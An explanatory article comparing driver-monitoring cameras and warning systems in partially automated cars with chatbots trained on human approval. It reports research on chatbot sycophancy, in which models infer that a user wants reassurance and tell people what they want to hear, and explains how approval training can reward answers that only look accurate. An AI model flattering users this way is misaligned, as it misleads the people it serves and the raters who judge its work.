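# Systems that model their operators: driver monitoring, adaptive automation and AI trained on human approval

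## What it means for a machine to model its operator

Some machines estimate the state of the person in charge of them and change what they do when the estimate changes. Ford's hands-free driving system, BlueCruise, for example, uses a small camera on the steering column to follow the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks down at a phone for more than five seconds, a message lights up behind the wheel and a chime sounds. If the driver keeps looking down, the sound becomes continuous, the car adds a warning the driver can feel, and finally it brakes to a crawl or a stop. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes this sequence in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), its investigation of two collisions that killed three people.

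In the other case, a chatbot models its user from text, without a camera. Suppose someone writes that they felt left out when a friend did not invite them to her wedding. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) gave messages like this to large language models, the software behind chatbots, and asked for the most probable descriptions of the writer. For the wedding message, Llama-70B gave a probability of one half to a person who was hurt and wanted reassurance that their feelings were normal. A reply based on that guess will tend to comfort the writer and take their side, whatever happened between the two friends. Researchers call this habit of telling people what they want to hear, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, sycophancy.

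Drivers and chatbot users are both operators, meaning people who supervise or judge a machine's work. An operator model is any estimate of the operator that changes what the system does, whether engineers built it in or training produced it. Calling it an estimate does not imply that the system thinks or understands, and Cheng and colleagues give the same caution about their word "assumptions".

### Partial automation and the person who watches it

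SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0, where the human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the human does none. BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot are Level 2, or partial automation, systems. They steer and control speed while the driver supervises throughout. Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* that a Level 2 driver has to watch the road as if driving, while a Level 3 motorway system may let the driver watch a film until it prompts the driver to take over. Partial automation is a convenience, and there is little evidence that it makes driving safer. NTSB cites a comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, which found no lower crash rate in cars with partial automation than in similar cars with only crash-avoidance features.

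A driver has to watch the road because the automation has limits, some of which the driver may not know about. Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this design because at that speed the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, causing the car to brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual contains general warnings but does not specify this limit. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph in hands-free mode hit a Honda that was stationary in its lane, without the system or the Ford's driver braking, and killed the Honda's driver.

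Such moments are rare. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) cites an analysis of one partially automated vehicle on public roads whose driver needed to act only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 mph. In between, the driver has to stay ready to notice rare events and act on them. This task is called vigilance, and people do it badly. In the standard experiments, from the 1940s and 1950s, Mackworth found that radar operators caught fewer signals as a watch went on. Most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off.

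Bainbridge (1983) made this a general criticism of automation. In *Ironies of automation* she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention to a source where very little happens. Designers automate the routine work and leave the emergencies to the human, who then needs more skill but gets less practice.

Driving seems to follow the pattern. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton studied people whose only task was to watch for road hazards during a 40-minute simulated automated drive. Detection fell steeply and reactions slowed. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) puts the drop in detection at 30% between the start and end of the drive. The participants also found the watching demanding and stressful. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated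 driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) describes an experiment by Greenlee's group in which drivers who steered for themselves showed no change over time, while those under partial automation became worse at telling dangerous stopped vehicles from harmless ones. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, which were used in 18 of the 20 papers that McWilliams and Ward reviewed.

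One explanation for why watching a reliable machine wears attention down is underload. Holding attention on a task that asks for almost nothing still uses attention up, and the mind wanders. The other is complacency, in which the operator checks the machine less often than its faults warrant. Complacency grows with reliability. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that people who run systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure. In one experiment summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more failures when the machine was less reliable, but still did worse than people doing the job by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it.

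However, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), whose experiment gave the first measured evidence of complacency, found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, regardless of how reliable the automation was. This is hard to reconcile with Greenlee's result, because his drivers also had no other task and still got worse. Automation also frees the attention that steering takes. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a survey of the field, cites a meta-study in which drivers were more aware of their surroundings under automation than when driving by hand if researchers told them to attend to traffic or they had a reason to.

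Drivers may use the attention that automation frees to look away from the road. Jalal Eddine and colleagues cite a study in which the share of driving time spent looking at the road fell from 76% in manual driving to 64% under automation. In their own simulator experiment, 27 people passed billboards in manual and automated drives, then took a surprise memory test. They recognised more of the billboards from the automated drive.

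A car that depends on its driver's attention has a reason to check for it. Railways tried this first. Dead-man pedals and acknowledgement buttons require a train driver to make a small, regular movement as proof of wakefulness, but *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) recounts that drivers learned to make the movement by habit while their vigilance sank. Early partial automation in cars repeated the mistake by measuring small turning forces on the steering wheel. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* mentions that some drivers fooled it by hanging an object on the wheel. According to Deans and colleagues, manufacturers turned to cameras that track gaze and, for drowsiness, the eyelids, because of evidence of such tricks and the arrival of systems that were hands-free by design. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024)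 points out that no product on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, so even with a camera, a car has to infer attention from what the driver's hands and eyes are doing.

### Five parts of an operator model

Five questions are enough to describe any system of this kind, and the answers can be used to compare a car with a chatbot without assuming that the two work the same way inside.

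| | Hands-free BlueCruise | A chatbot trained on approval |
|---|---|---|
| What does it observe? | Direction of gaze and position of the head | The text of the conversation |
| What does it estimate? | Whether the driver has looked away from the road for more than five seconds | What sort of answer this person is likely to welcome |
| What objective does it serve? | A driver who watches the road | Answers that people approve of |
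| How does it act on the person? | Messages, chimes, a warning by touch, braking | The content and tone of its answers |
| What changes it afterwards? | Engineers at Ford, sometimes under outside pressure | More training on people's reactions |

It is easy to confuse a system's estimate of its operator with the objective the estimate serves. Suppose a chatbot estimates that a user is frightened about a diagnosis. It could respond by stating the plain facts more gently, or by leaving out the unwelcome ones. Knowing that a system models its operator is therefore of very little use without also knowing what the model is for.

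A system also has to use something it can measure in place of its objective, and the two can differ. BlueCruise is meant in part to keep drivers attentive, but it counts the seconds since the driver last looked ahead, and a look of 0.2 seconds resets the count. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked mostly at the navigation screen and glanced at the road three times, for about one second in total. The monitor classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning in that time. When NTSB investigators tested a similar car with the driver looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, the system recorded the driver as looking through the windshield.

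Investigators found these faults using data from the wrecked car, and recommended that Ford change the monitor in its new vehicles so that it adds up repeated short glances. The monitor did not adjust itself after the crash, and a driver who finds the chime irritating cannot train it to chime less. In approval training, by contrast, the reaction of the person being modelled changes the system.

### Training on approval

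Developers first train a language model to continue text, using a very large collection of human writing. That makes it fluent but not especially helpful, so they train it further on people's judgements. Usually, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers repeatedly adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers also use signals from the finished product, such as a thumbs-up under a reply. Each such choice or reaction is an approval signal, and approval training means adjusting a model so that its outputs get more favourable signals.

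A program trained on human approval can, in principle, form an estimate of the person rating it without anyone asking for one or writing down a description of that person. The program benefits from anything that helps it predict approval, including facts about the rater. If raters check claims carefully, accurate answers are rated more highly. If they cannot check, answers that only look accurate are rated just as highly, and if they enjoy agreement, agreeing with them also raises the rating.

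### Rater, user and supervisor

"Operator" covers three different roles here. A rater judges answers during training, often as paid work, and may never use the finished product. A user uses the finished system and reacts to it. A supervisor watches a system while it acts and can stop it or take over.

A driver is mainly a supervisor, whose job is to watch the road and use the brake, although the driver's conduct can also reach Ford's engineers through the records Ford collects, with the owner's consent, to evaluate BlueCruise. The person who judges a chatbot is usually a rater or a user, and nobody expects either of them to watch hours of uneventful operation in case something goes wrong. Fatigue is also less dangerous in a rater, because it only makes the training data a little worse, while a tired driver can kill someone within seconds. It is therefore fairer to assess a chatbot by whether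 it leaves people better or worse able to judge its work than by whether it keeps them as vigilant as a driver needs to be.

The roles also differ in timing. A car estimates one driver's state and immediately acts on that driver. In approval training, the rater whose choices shaped the model and the user who later receives its answer are usually strangers. The model learns something closer to a general picture of what people like, then fits it to a particular user from cues in the conversation. Sometimes one person holds more than one role. A programmer who approves an AI system's proposed changes or sends them back is a supervisor, and if the developer also trains on those decisions, the programmer is a rater too. This case most closely resembles the driver's, because the system would be training on the approval of the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

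Driver monitors model the operator to keep that person engaged in the task, while approval-trained models do it to win that person's approval. The claim about driver monitors matches how engineers describe their aim. *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals*, a paper on partial automation, presents modelling the driver as a way to give feedback that keeps the driver fit to supervise. That claim would be wrong if manufacturers in practice set their monitors to avoid annoying customers.

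Approval training may not be why a chatbot guesses that its users want reassurance, even in the case of the wedding message. Cheng and colleagues offer a different explanation. They found that people expect more objective answers from an AI than from another person asked the same question, and they argue that models trained on conversations between humans do not account for this difference. If they are right, a chatbot could come to treat its users as people in need of comfort before anyone had rewarded it for pleasing them, and approval training would be responsible only for what it added to that tendency.

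## How a driver-monitoring camera estimates attention and drowsiness

A car has to turn what its sensors pick up into a verdict such as "distracted" or "drowsy" while the driver goes on driving.

The simplest sensors are in the steering wheel. Some measure torque, the turning force on the wheel, as in early partial automation, and others detect the touch of a hand electrically. Either kind can show at most that the driver is holding the wheel. To look for drowsiness, manufacturers used steering patterns. A tired driver makes fewer tiny corrections and more large, sudden ones, and the car wanders in its lane. Deans and colleagues describe two early systems. Volvo's, from 2007, estimated alertness from the car's position between the lane markings. Mercedes-Benz's, from 2009, combined steering movements with more than 70 other measurements, including crosswinds and road smoothness.

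Steering is a poor guide to a driver's alertness at town speeds. The software also needs time to learn the driver's habits, and EU rules allow up to 30 minutes for this. Under partial automation the car does the steering, so there is almost no driver input to measure.

A camera aimed at the face avoids these limits. It works in infrared light, which the driver cannot see, so it can operate at night. In a typical system, software finds the face in each frame and marks landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. The arrangement of the landmarks shows which way the head is pointing, and the position of the pupil shows how far the eye has turned within the head. Together these give the direction of gaze. The software then uses a map of the cabin to work out whether the driver is looking at the road ahead, a mirror, the central screen, their lap or somewhere else.

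Small errors matter in that last step. If the top of the steering wheel is 70 centimetres from the driver's eyes, an error of five degrees moves the estimated point of gaze there by about six centimetres, which may be enough for the system to classify a look at a phone as a look at the road.

The camera also measures how far the eyes are open. Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of the scheme that gives new cars in Europe their star ratings for safety, defines this opening as the gap between the upper and lower lids, measured halfway between the corners of the eye.

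### Owls and lizards

Engineers distinguish two ways of looking away, which they name after animals. In an owl movement, the head turns towards the target and the eyes follow. In a lizard movement, the face keeps pointing forward and the eyes do most or all of the moving. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) gives a test driver at most 0.48 seconds (12 video frames) to complete an owl movement and 0.16 seconds (four frames) to complete a lizard movement.

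An owl movement, in which the driver turns the whole head, is fairly easy to detect even when dark glasses hide the eyes. In a lizard movement, the eyes move but the head barely turns. If the software cannot track the eyes and uses head direction instead, it will classify a driver who is reading a phone behind the steering wheel as attentive. A report published by the European Commission recommends using head direction only as a backup, because it gives a rough and sometimes wrong estimate of gaze.

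Euro NCAP's protocol therefore scores the two movements separately. Its "advanced" phone-use category consists entirely of lizard movements towards phones held high on the rim of the wheel, in front of the instruments, or in the driver's view through the windscreen. BlueCruise missed a phone in a similar position when NTSB tested the system.

### From glances to a verdict

A driver-monitoring system has to interpret a stream of gaze directions and eyelid openings before it can judge whether the driver is attentive or drowsy. Euro NCAP's definitions of July 2026 show what that interpretation involves.

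| State | What counts as the state |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
| Short distraction | Repeated looks away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
| Phone use | Short distraction in which the repeated looks go to a phone |
| Drowsiness | A level above 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, or an equivalent |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
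| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more |
| Unresponsive driver | Eyes closed for 6 seconds or more, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning |

The rule for short distraction covers drivers who keep looking back at the road but never for long enough to take it in. Suppose a driver types an address into the navigation screen in six glances of 1.8 seconds each, looking at the road for two seconds between them. No glance comes near three seconds, so none counts as a long distraction. But one second into the sixth glance, the driver's total time looking away reaches ten seconds. Only 20 seconds have passed since the first glance began, so this is a short distraction.

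That result depends on how long the driver must look at the road before the count returns to zero, which each manufacturer decides. The example works as described if the setting is three seconds, but at two seconds every look back at the road resets the count, so it never rises above 1.8 seconds. In the BlueCruise system that the NTSB examined, a look of 0.2 seconds was enough to reset it.

AttenD, an algorithm that the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute developed with the carmaker Saab, handles the same problem without an abrupt reset. It keeps a time buffer of at most two seconds, which falls in real time while the driver looks away and rises again, after a delay of a tenth of a second, when the driver looks back. If the buffer reaches zero, the algorithm classes the driver as distracted. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the buffer represents how much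 information about the road the driver still has. AttenD also distinguishes glances that safe driving requires, such as those at mirrors and the speedometer, from glances unrelated to driving. When the driver checks a mirror, the buffer starts to fall only after a short delay.

A driver might look away for one second three times, with half a second on the road between glances. The first glance lowers the buffer from 2.0 to 1.0. Looking back for half a second, less the delay, restores 0.4 and brings it to 1.4. The second glance lowers it to 0.4, and the next look back raises it to 0.8. The buffer runs out 0.8 seconds into the third glance, less than four seconds after the first glance began.

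Neither of Euro NCAP's rules would flag this driver, who has looked away for three seconds in total and never for more than one at a time. AttenD would not flag the driver with the navigation screen, because each 1.8-second glance lowers the buffer to 0.2 and two seconds of looking at the road refill it. The two methods give opposite results for both drivers from the same eye measurements.

The choice could have mattered in the San Antonio crash, where BlueCruise classed the driver as attentive although he looked away for about four of the last five seconds. Even if his AttenD buffer had been full at the start, it would have covered at most three seconds of looking away, including what he could have restored in the remaining second. AttenD would therefore have classed him as distracted at least a second before the impact. At his speed, however, the car would travel only 33 metres in a second,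 and he would still have had to react.

*Technical support to assess the upgrades necessary to the advanced driver distraction warning systems*, a study for the European Commission by Laxton, Oliveira and colleagues (2022), found no agreement among researchers or manufacturers on how long a driver can look away before counting as distracted. Some researchers put the limit as low as two seconds, while manufacturers were still trying to make their systems reliable at longer times. The Commission's earlier report found recommendations of 1.6 and 2 seconds, and cited evidence that crash risk rises significantly when a glance lasts more than two seconds. Current rules are more lenient. Deans and colleagues report that EU law requires a warning after 3.5 seconds of looking down at 50 km/h or more, and after six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. The UN regulation on partial automation allows five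 seconds of looking away, which at 65 mph is about 87 metres further than a car travels in two seconds.

A fixed limit on glance time may not suit every situation, because a two-second glance away from the road is riskier in heavy traffic than on an empty motorway. *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* presents a successor, AttenD2.0, which has several buffers and takes the driving situation into account. An American project, *Exploratory Development of Algorithms for Determining Driver Attention Status*, used video of 24 people in ordinary driving to judge how distracted they were, then built four buffer algorithms to estimate this automatically. The best one combined the exact places the driver looked with the car's speed. *Improving Methods to Measure Attentiveness through Driver Monitoring*, from the US university research centre Safe-D, concludes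 that an algorithm should use at least both, because glance location alone is not enough to determine whether a driver is attentive.

Software can also learn the rule from examples instead of having engineers write it by hand. In a related report, Safe-D describes training machine-learning models on driving events that people had reviewed on video. Such a classifier can combine many weak signs, but it also learns any mistakes the reviewers made, and it is harder to inspect than a balance that runs down from two seconds to zero.

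### Eyelids and sleepiness

The traditional measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the share of time the eyelids are at least 80% closed. If a camera records 30 frames a second for one minute, or 1,800 frames, and the driver's eyes are at least 80% closed in 270 of them, PERCLOS is 270 divided by 1,800, or 15%.

The software has to judge how closed an eye is relative to how wide that driver's eyes normally open. Euro NCAP requires a monitor to work for people whose eyes open between 6 and 12 millimetres when they are awake and attentive. An eye that normally opens 6 millimetres is 80% closed when the gap is 1.2 millimetres, while one that opens 12 millimetres is 80% closed at 2.4. A monitor that used the same gap as its threshold for everyone would tend to wrongly detect drowsiness in people with narrow eyes and miss it in people with wide ones.

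PERCLOS is an average over time, so it can miss a single dangerously long eye closure. In an invented example, a wide-awake driver who blinks 15 times a minute, for a tenth of a second each time, has a PERCLOS of 2.5%. A driver whose eyes close once in that minute, for a second and a half, has the same score. Euro NCAP therefore defines microsleep and sleep by the length of a single closure and treats drowsiness, which builds up gradually, as a separate state.

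No visible sign marks the point at which a driver becomes drowsy, so Euro NCAP refers to the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate how sleepy they feel from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). At 7 a person is sleepy but makes no effort to stay awake, and at 8 staying awake takes some effort. EU law requires a warning at 8 and permits one at 7. Because a camera cannot measure effort, manufacturers have to find a combination of eyelid movements, steering and other signs that correlates with ratings high enough for a warning, and the car uses those signs in place of the rating.

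Brain signals can reveal the onset of drowsiness earlier than a camera can, according to Deans and colleagues, but most of the sensors are too intrusive for a car.

### How often the monitor is wrong

A 2022 review by Albadawi's group, summarised by Deans and colleagues, found that drowsiness detection was 72% to nearly 100% accurate for systems that use images, 79% to 99% for those that combine methods, and as low as 62% for those that rely on the vehicle's behaviour. Most of these figures come from laboratories, each with its own data and procedure, and many of the people tested were acting, for example by pretending to yawn. Deans and colleagues found no published accuracy figures from a standard test for the systems on sale.

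Regulators and rating bodies set much lower targets. EU law requires drowsiness monitors to have a sensitivity of at least 40%, meaning they detect at least four in ten cases. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025), which covers the evidence manufacturers should submit, also suggests 40% for drowsiness, microsleep and sleep. It suggests 60% for phone use and short distraction, and 80% for most kinds of long distraction. For false alerts, it suggests no more than one per 20 hours of driving for each kind of distraction, one per two hours for drowsiness and other impairment, and one per 200 hours for sleep. Euro NCAP's figures are guide values, and a manufacturer can miss them without failing.

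China's national standard requires a detection rate of at least 95% in a test where a robot with a movable face, sitting in a stationary car, closes its eyes, yawns or holds a phone. Detecting that a robot's eyes are shut is much easier than detecting that a person is struggling to stay awake, so the gap between 95% and 40% probably reflects the difference in tasks more than the technology.

For Euro NCAP, manufacturers measure detection of distraction on short recordings of people following a script, and false alerts on long recordings of ordinary driving. The guidance suggests 30 to 100 hours of ordinary driving by day and the same by night, which is too little to check the rarest errors. For an unresponsive driver, the guide value is one false alert in 1,000 hours, but even if there were no false alerts in 200 hours, the suggested maximum, the result would be statistically compatible with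 a rate of one in 67 hours.

Many errors begin with a poor view of the face. Sunglasses are a well-known cause, but their effect depends on how much infrared light the lenses let through, which may differ from how dark they look. Euro NCAP expects a monitor to work normally if the lenses pass more than 70% of the light that the camera uses. If they pass less than 15%, the system may stop working, provided it notifies the driver within ten seconds. The same exception applies to hats, a long fringe, thick eyelash make-up and a hand at the top of the wheel, which can block a camera mounted behind it. Euro NCAP makes no such allowance for lighting, from near darkness to full daylight, for skin colour, face masks or beards, or for the driver's height and seating position, which change the camera's angle and distance.

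According to a specification quoted by Deans and colleagues, one fatigue alarm outside such schemes, designed for fitting to existing vehicles, does not work for people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows. The alarm normally sounds when the eyes have been closed for more than two seconds, but waits four to seven seconds if the driver was talking or moving a lot beforehand. Talking is the only everyday behaviour on Euro NCAP's list during which a monitor has to keep working. For eating, laughing, singing and sneezing, the manufacturer only has to report what happens.

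The camera can also be right about where a driver is looking but wrong about whether the driver is attentive. A driver waiting to change lanes may have good reason to watch a mirror for three seconds. Euro NCAP still counts this as a long distraction because the driver is not looking ahead, but it gives no points for a warning about it. It gives points for preparing the car, for example by making the forward collision warning or emergency braking act at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver. Most drivers will never notice if the car does this because of a wrong estimate.

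Even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms if the state it looks for is rare. Take some invented figures. A monitor checks drivers 10,000 times, and in 1% of the checks, or 100, the driver really is drowsy. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it catches 90 of these. Its specificity, the share of alert drivers whom it correctly leaves alone, is 95%, so it wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. The monitor raises 585 alarms, and 90 of them, about 15%, are true. In general:

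share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Catching every drowsy driver would raise the share of alarms that are true only to 17%. To make half the alarms true, the manufacturer would have to raise specificity from 95% to about 99.1%. Accuracy alone is a bad way to compare monitors, because this one is right in just under 95% of checks, while one that never sounded would be right in 99%.

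Euro NCAP's guide values for drowsiness give a similar result. If a driver becomes drowsy once in every 20 hours at the wheel (again an invented figure), 100 hours of driving include five episodes. A monitor with 40% sensitivity detects two of them and, at one false alert every two hours, also gives 50 false alerts. A manufacturer could detect more episodes by lowering the threshold, but this would also increase false alerts. Deans and colleagues suggest that the low detection targets may reflect a wish to limit false alerts, which could lead drivers to switch the monitor off and lose its protection.

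### Looking at the road and thinking of something else

Even a camera that works perfectly can miss mind-wandering, which partial automation makes worse. A driver whose mind has wandered may sit upright with eyes open and on the road, and so count as attentive under every rule in Euro NCAP's table. Deans and colleagues cite a review for NHTSA by Prendez's group, which reported studies in which drivers using partial automation frequently failed to respond promptly to an emerging threat, even with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. EU law covers only visual distraction, on the grounds that the technology for detecting other kinds is immature, and Euro NCAP does not expect to assess mental distraction before 2029.

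Drivers who are deep in thought tend to stare at the centre of the road and check their mirrors and surroundings less. An algorithm by Victor, which NHTSA describes, uses this concentration of gaze as a possible sign of cognitive distraction. In Victor's research, looking at the road centre more than 92% of the time suggested cognitive distraction, while a share below 58% over one minute triggered a warning for visual distraction. However, a careful driver in fog or close behind a lorry may also stare straight ahead, and a warning based on the upper limit would then discourage the behaviour that the monitor is supposed to encourage.

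### Checking the estimate against the driver's real state

Engineers can test a monitor's gaze estimate against an independent reference. On a test track, Euro NCAP's driver looks at a chosen spot while a laboratory records the eyes at 25 frames a second or more. For a long distraction, the warning should come within 0.2 seconds of the time the manufacturer has declared. In recordings of ordinary driving, reviewers judge whether each alert was correct. Under Euro NCAP's guidance, an alert is false if it does not fit the manufacturer's definition of distraction, for example if it comes after two seconds in a system that should wait for three. An alert can therefore count as correct even if the driver had the traffic fully in view a moment earlier.

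The usual standard for drowsiness is the Karolinska scale, on which people rate their own sleepiness. EU rules require manufacturers to test at least ten people, on the road or in a simulator, and to compare the monitor's output with these ratings or another valid measure. Self-ratings are weaker evidence than video because sleepy people may misjudge how sleepy they are. They are also hard to collect, since researchers cannot ethically ask exhausted people to drive on public roads. Laxton and colleagues met the same obstacle with distraction, and had too little research to propose an official test that would cover a wide range of drivers. Video is little help in identifying mind-wandering, because a reviewer sees the same calm face that the camera recorded.

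Some of these standards are weak, but none of them depends on whether the driver likes the monitor. A driver's annoyance at a chime does not change how long they looked at a phone, and Euro NCAP does not allow a setting that lets drivers make the detection less sensitive. Euro NCAP does rely on the test driver's reports during its drives on public roads. The driver notes any distraction alert that sounds while they are looking at the road, and any drowsiness alert that sounds while they feel wide awake. When it awards points, Euro NCAP separately considers whether people will put up with the alerts.

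## What warnings and lockouts do, and what drivers learn from them

When most cars class a driver as inattentive, they try to get the driver's attention back in steps, each harder to ignore than the last.

In the 2020 Tesla Model 3s that Mueller and colleagues studied, the first warning was silent. A small icon of two hands on a wheel appeared on the central screen with an instruction to turn the wheel slightly, and a blue light flashed at the top of the display. If the driver did nothing for up to about 15 seconds, the hands in the icon turned red, the light flashed faster and a short tone sounded, followed by two tones. Finally, a large red icon appeared in the middle of the screen, the tone became continuous and the car slowed. Autopilot's steering was then unavailable for the rest of the trip, which is called a lockout. A driver who tried to switch it back on got a message explaining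 the lockout.

The first warning is mild so that it annoys drivers less and is less likely to startle them into swerving or braking hard. But a driver who is looking elsewhere won't see an icon, so the later steps add sound and, in some cars, vibration.

If the driver does not respond to the warnings, the car slows down. This would make a collision less severe, and it gives the driver a physical reason to take over. Most systems keep steering while they slow so that the car stays in its lane, and some models also make an emergency call. A car that slows or stops in live traffic is still a hazard. After the driver has taken over, the lockout removes the convenience that the driver was misusing. Regular users of partial automation tell researchers that they dislike the lockout far more than the reminders, which many find only mildly annoying.

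### The timings in UN Regulation 171

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes vehicle rules that many countries apply. Its rule for partial automation, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), requires a car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The regulation distinguishes a hands-on request, an eyes-on request and a direct control alert, which instructs the driver to immediately take back control of the steering, or of both steering and speed.

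The original version, in force since September 2024, sets these limits for speeds above 10 km/h. Each time is the latest the regulation allows, counted from when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel.

| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds |
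| Direct control alert | 13 seconds | No separate limit |
| Car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

At 65 mph a car travels about 520 metres in 18 seconds. Manufacturers can act sooner, skip steps or give several warnings at once. The first hands-on request may be purely visual, as it was in the Teslas. The first eyes-on request normally needs a sound or vibration as well, because the driver is looking away from the road.

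The regulation also defines what ends each warning. A hands-on request ends when the driver puts a hand on the wheel. An eyes-on request ends when the driver looks back at something relevant to driving, which excludes the instrument panel, for at least 0.2 seconds. BlueCruise uses the same figure. Manufacturers must also address repeated short looks away. The regulation suggests requiring a longer look back or warning the driver immediately, but lets manufacturers choose the numbers. While any of these warnings is active, the car may not begin a manoeuvre such as a lane change.

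The regulation requires a lockout for the rest of the drive only when the driver's inattention has made the car begin an emergency stop more than once. The Teslas, which predate the regulation, were stricter and locked the driver out after the first slowdown. But they took longer to make a noise, because their silent first step could last 15 seconds, whereas the regulation allows ten seconds between the first hands-on request and the stronger one.

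Later amendments relax the rule about hands. The first set, binding since 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025), covers systems that start manoeuvres themselves or skip hands-on requests (UNECE, *UN R171*, 2024). UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that countries adopted a second set in June 2026. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, cars will be able to overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on elsewhere. Without hands-on requests, a car must rely mainly on the camera to detect whether anyone is supervising it.

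There was little evidence about how well the earlier rules had worked. UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) includes a report of a drafting session in January 2026. China's representative asked there whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked something similar. The task force's chair replied that each new version added uses and was not a response to safety problems in the previous one. Norway's representative welcomed the stronger monitoring in the new draft but worried that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car brought partial automation too close to full automation.

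### Four weeks with Autopilot

People who use partial automation every day learn how long the car will wait. To find out what they do with that knowledge, Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 14 people with no experience of partial automation. Each received half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road, then had a Tesla Model 3 as a personal car for a month.

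Autopilot monitored these drivers only through the turning force on the steering wheel. The cars had a cabin camera, but at the time Autopilot did not use it to monitor drivers. The researchers installed their own cameras, and trained reviewers went frame by frame through the video of each sequence of reminders, the ten seconds before it and the ten seconds after. They noted where the driver's hands and eyes were and what else the driver was doing.

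The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. Drivers ended 98% of the sequences during the silent first step. Another 72 went further, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. The rates below are the study's estimates, which allow for differences between drivers.

| Week | First-step reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Average length of a first-step reminder | Lockouts |
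|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 3.45 seconds | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 3.00 seconds | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 3.00 seconds | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 3.08 seconds | 1 |

Between the first week and the fourth, first-step reminders became 26% more frequent (95% confidence interval 15% to 38%). Escalated reminders became 64% less frequent, but the interval is wide (23% to 83%) because there were only 38 of them in the first week and nine in the fourth.

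Mueller and colleagues interpret this as learning. At first, drivers sometimes stayed disengaged long enough to set off the louder warnings. Later they disengaged more often but for shorter periods, and responded before the sound began. Mueller and colleagues drew the same conclusion in the journal version, published in May 2025.

They also say that drivers learned to respond faster, which is only partly true. First-step reminders got shorter by about 0.4 seconds. But drivers whose hands were off the wheel when a reminder began took 2.77 seconds to put one back in the first week and 2.81 in the fourth. Perhaps drivers had learned how hard to push the wheel, or which other control would end the reminder, and so needed less time to end it once they had noticed it.

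Drivers could end a reminder without looking at the road. They nudged the wheel by hand in 63% of cases and with a knee or another part of the body in 3%. In 14% they turned a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which Autopilot also accepted as a sign that the driver was engaged. The reviewers could not identify the method in 19% of cases.

Many drivers also received reminders when they were already holding or touching the wheel. In about half of the first-step cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel beforehand but was not turning it enough for the sensor to register. The same was true in eight of the nine lockouts where the video showed the driver's hands at the start, so drivers could be inattentive for a long time even while touching the wheel.

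The reminder drew drivers' eyes away from the road. In the ten seconds before a first-step reminder, drivers spent 77% of the time looking at the road, mirrors or windows. This fell to 56% during the reminder and rose to 74% afterwards. The share of time spent looking at the central screen, where the icon appeared, rose from 12% to 32% during the reminder. Placing the message nearer the driver's view of the road might prevent some of this distraction.

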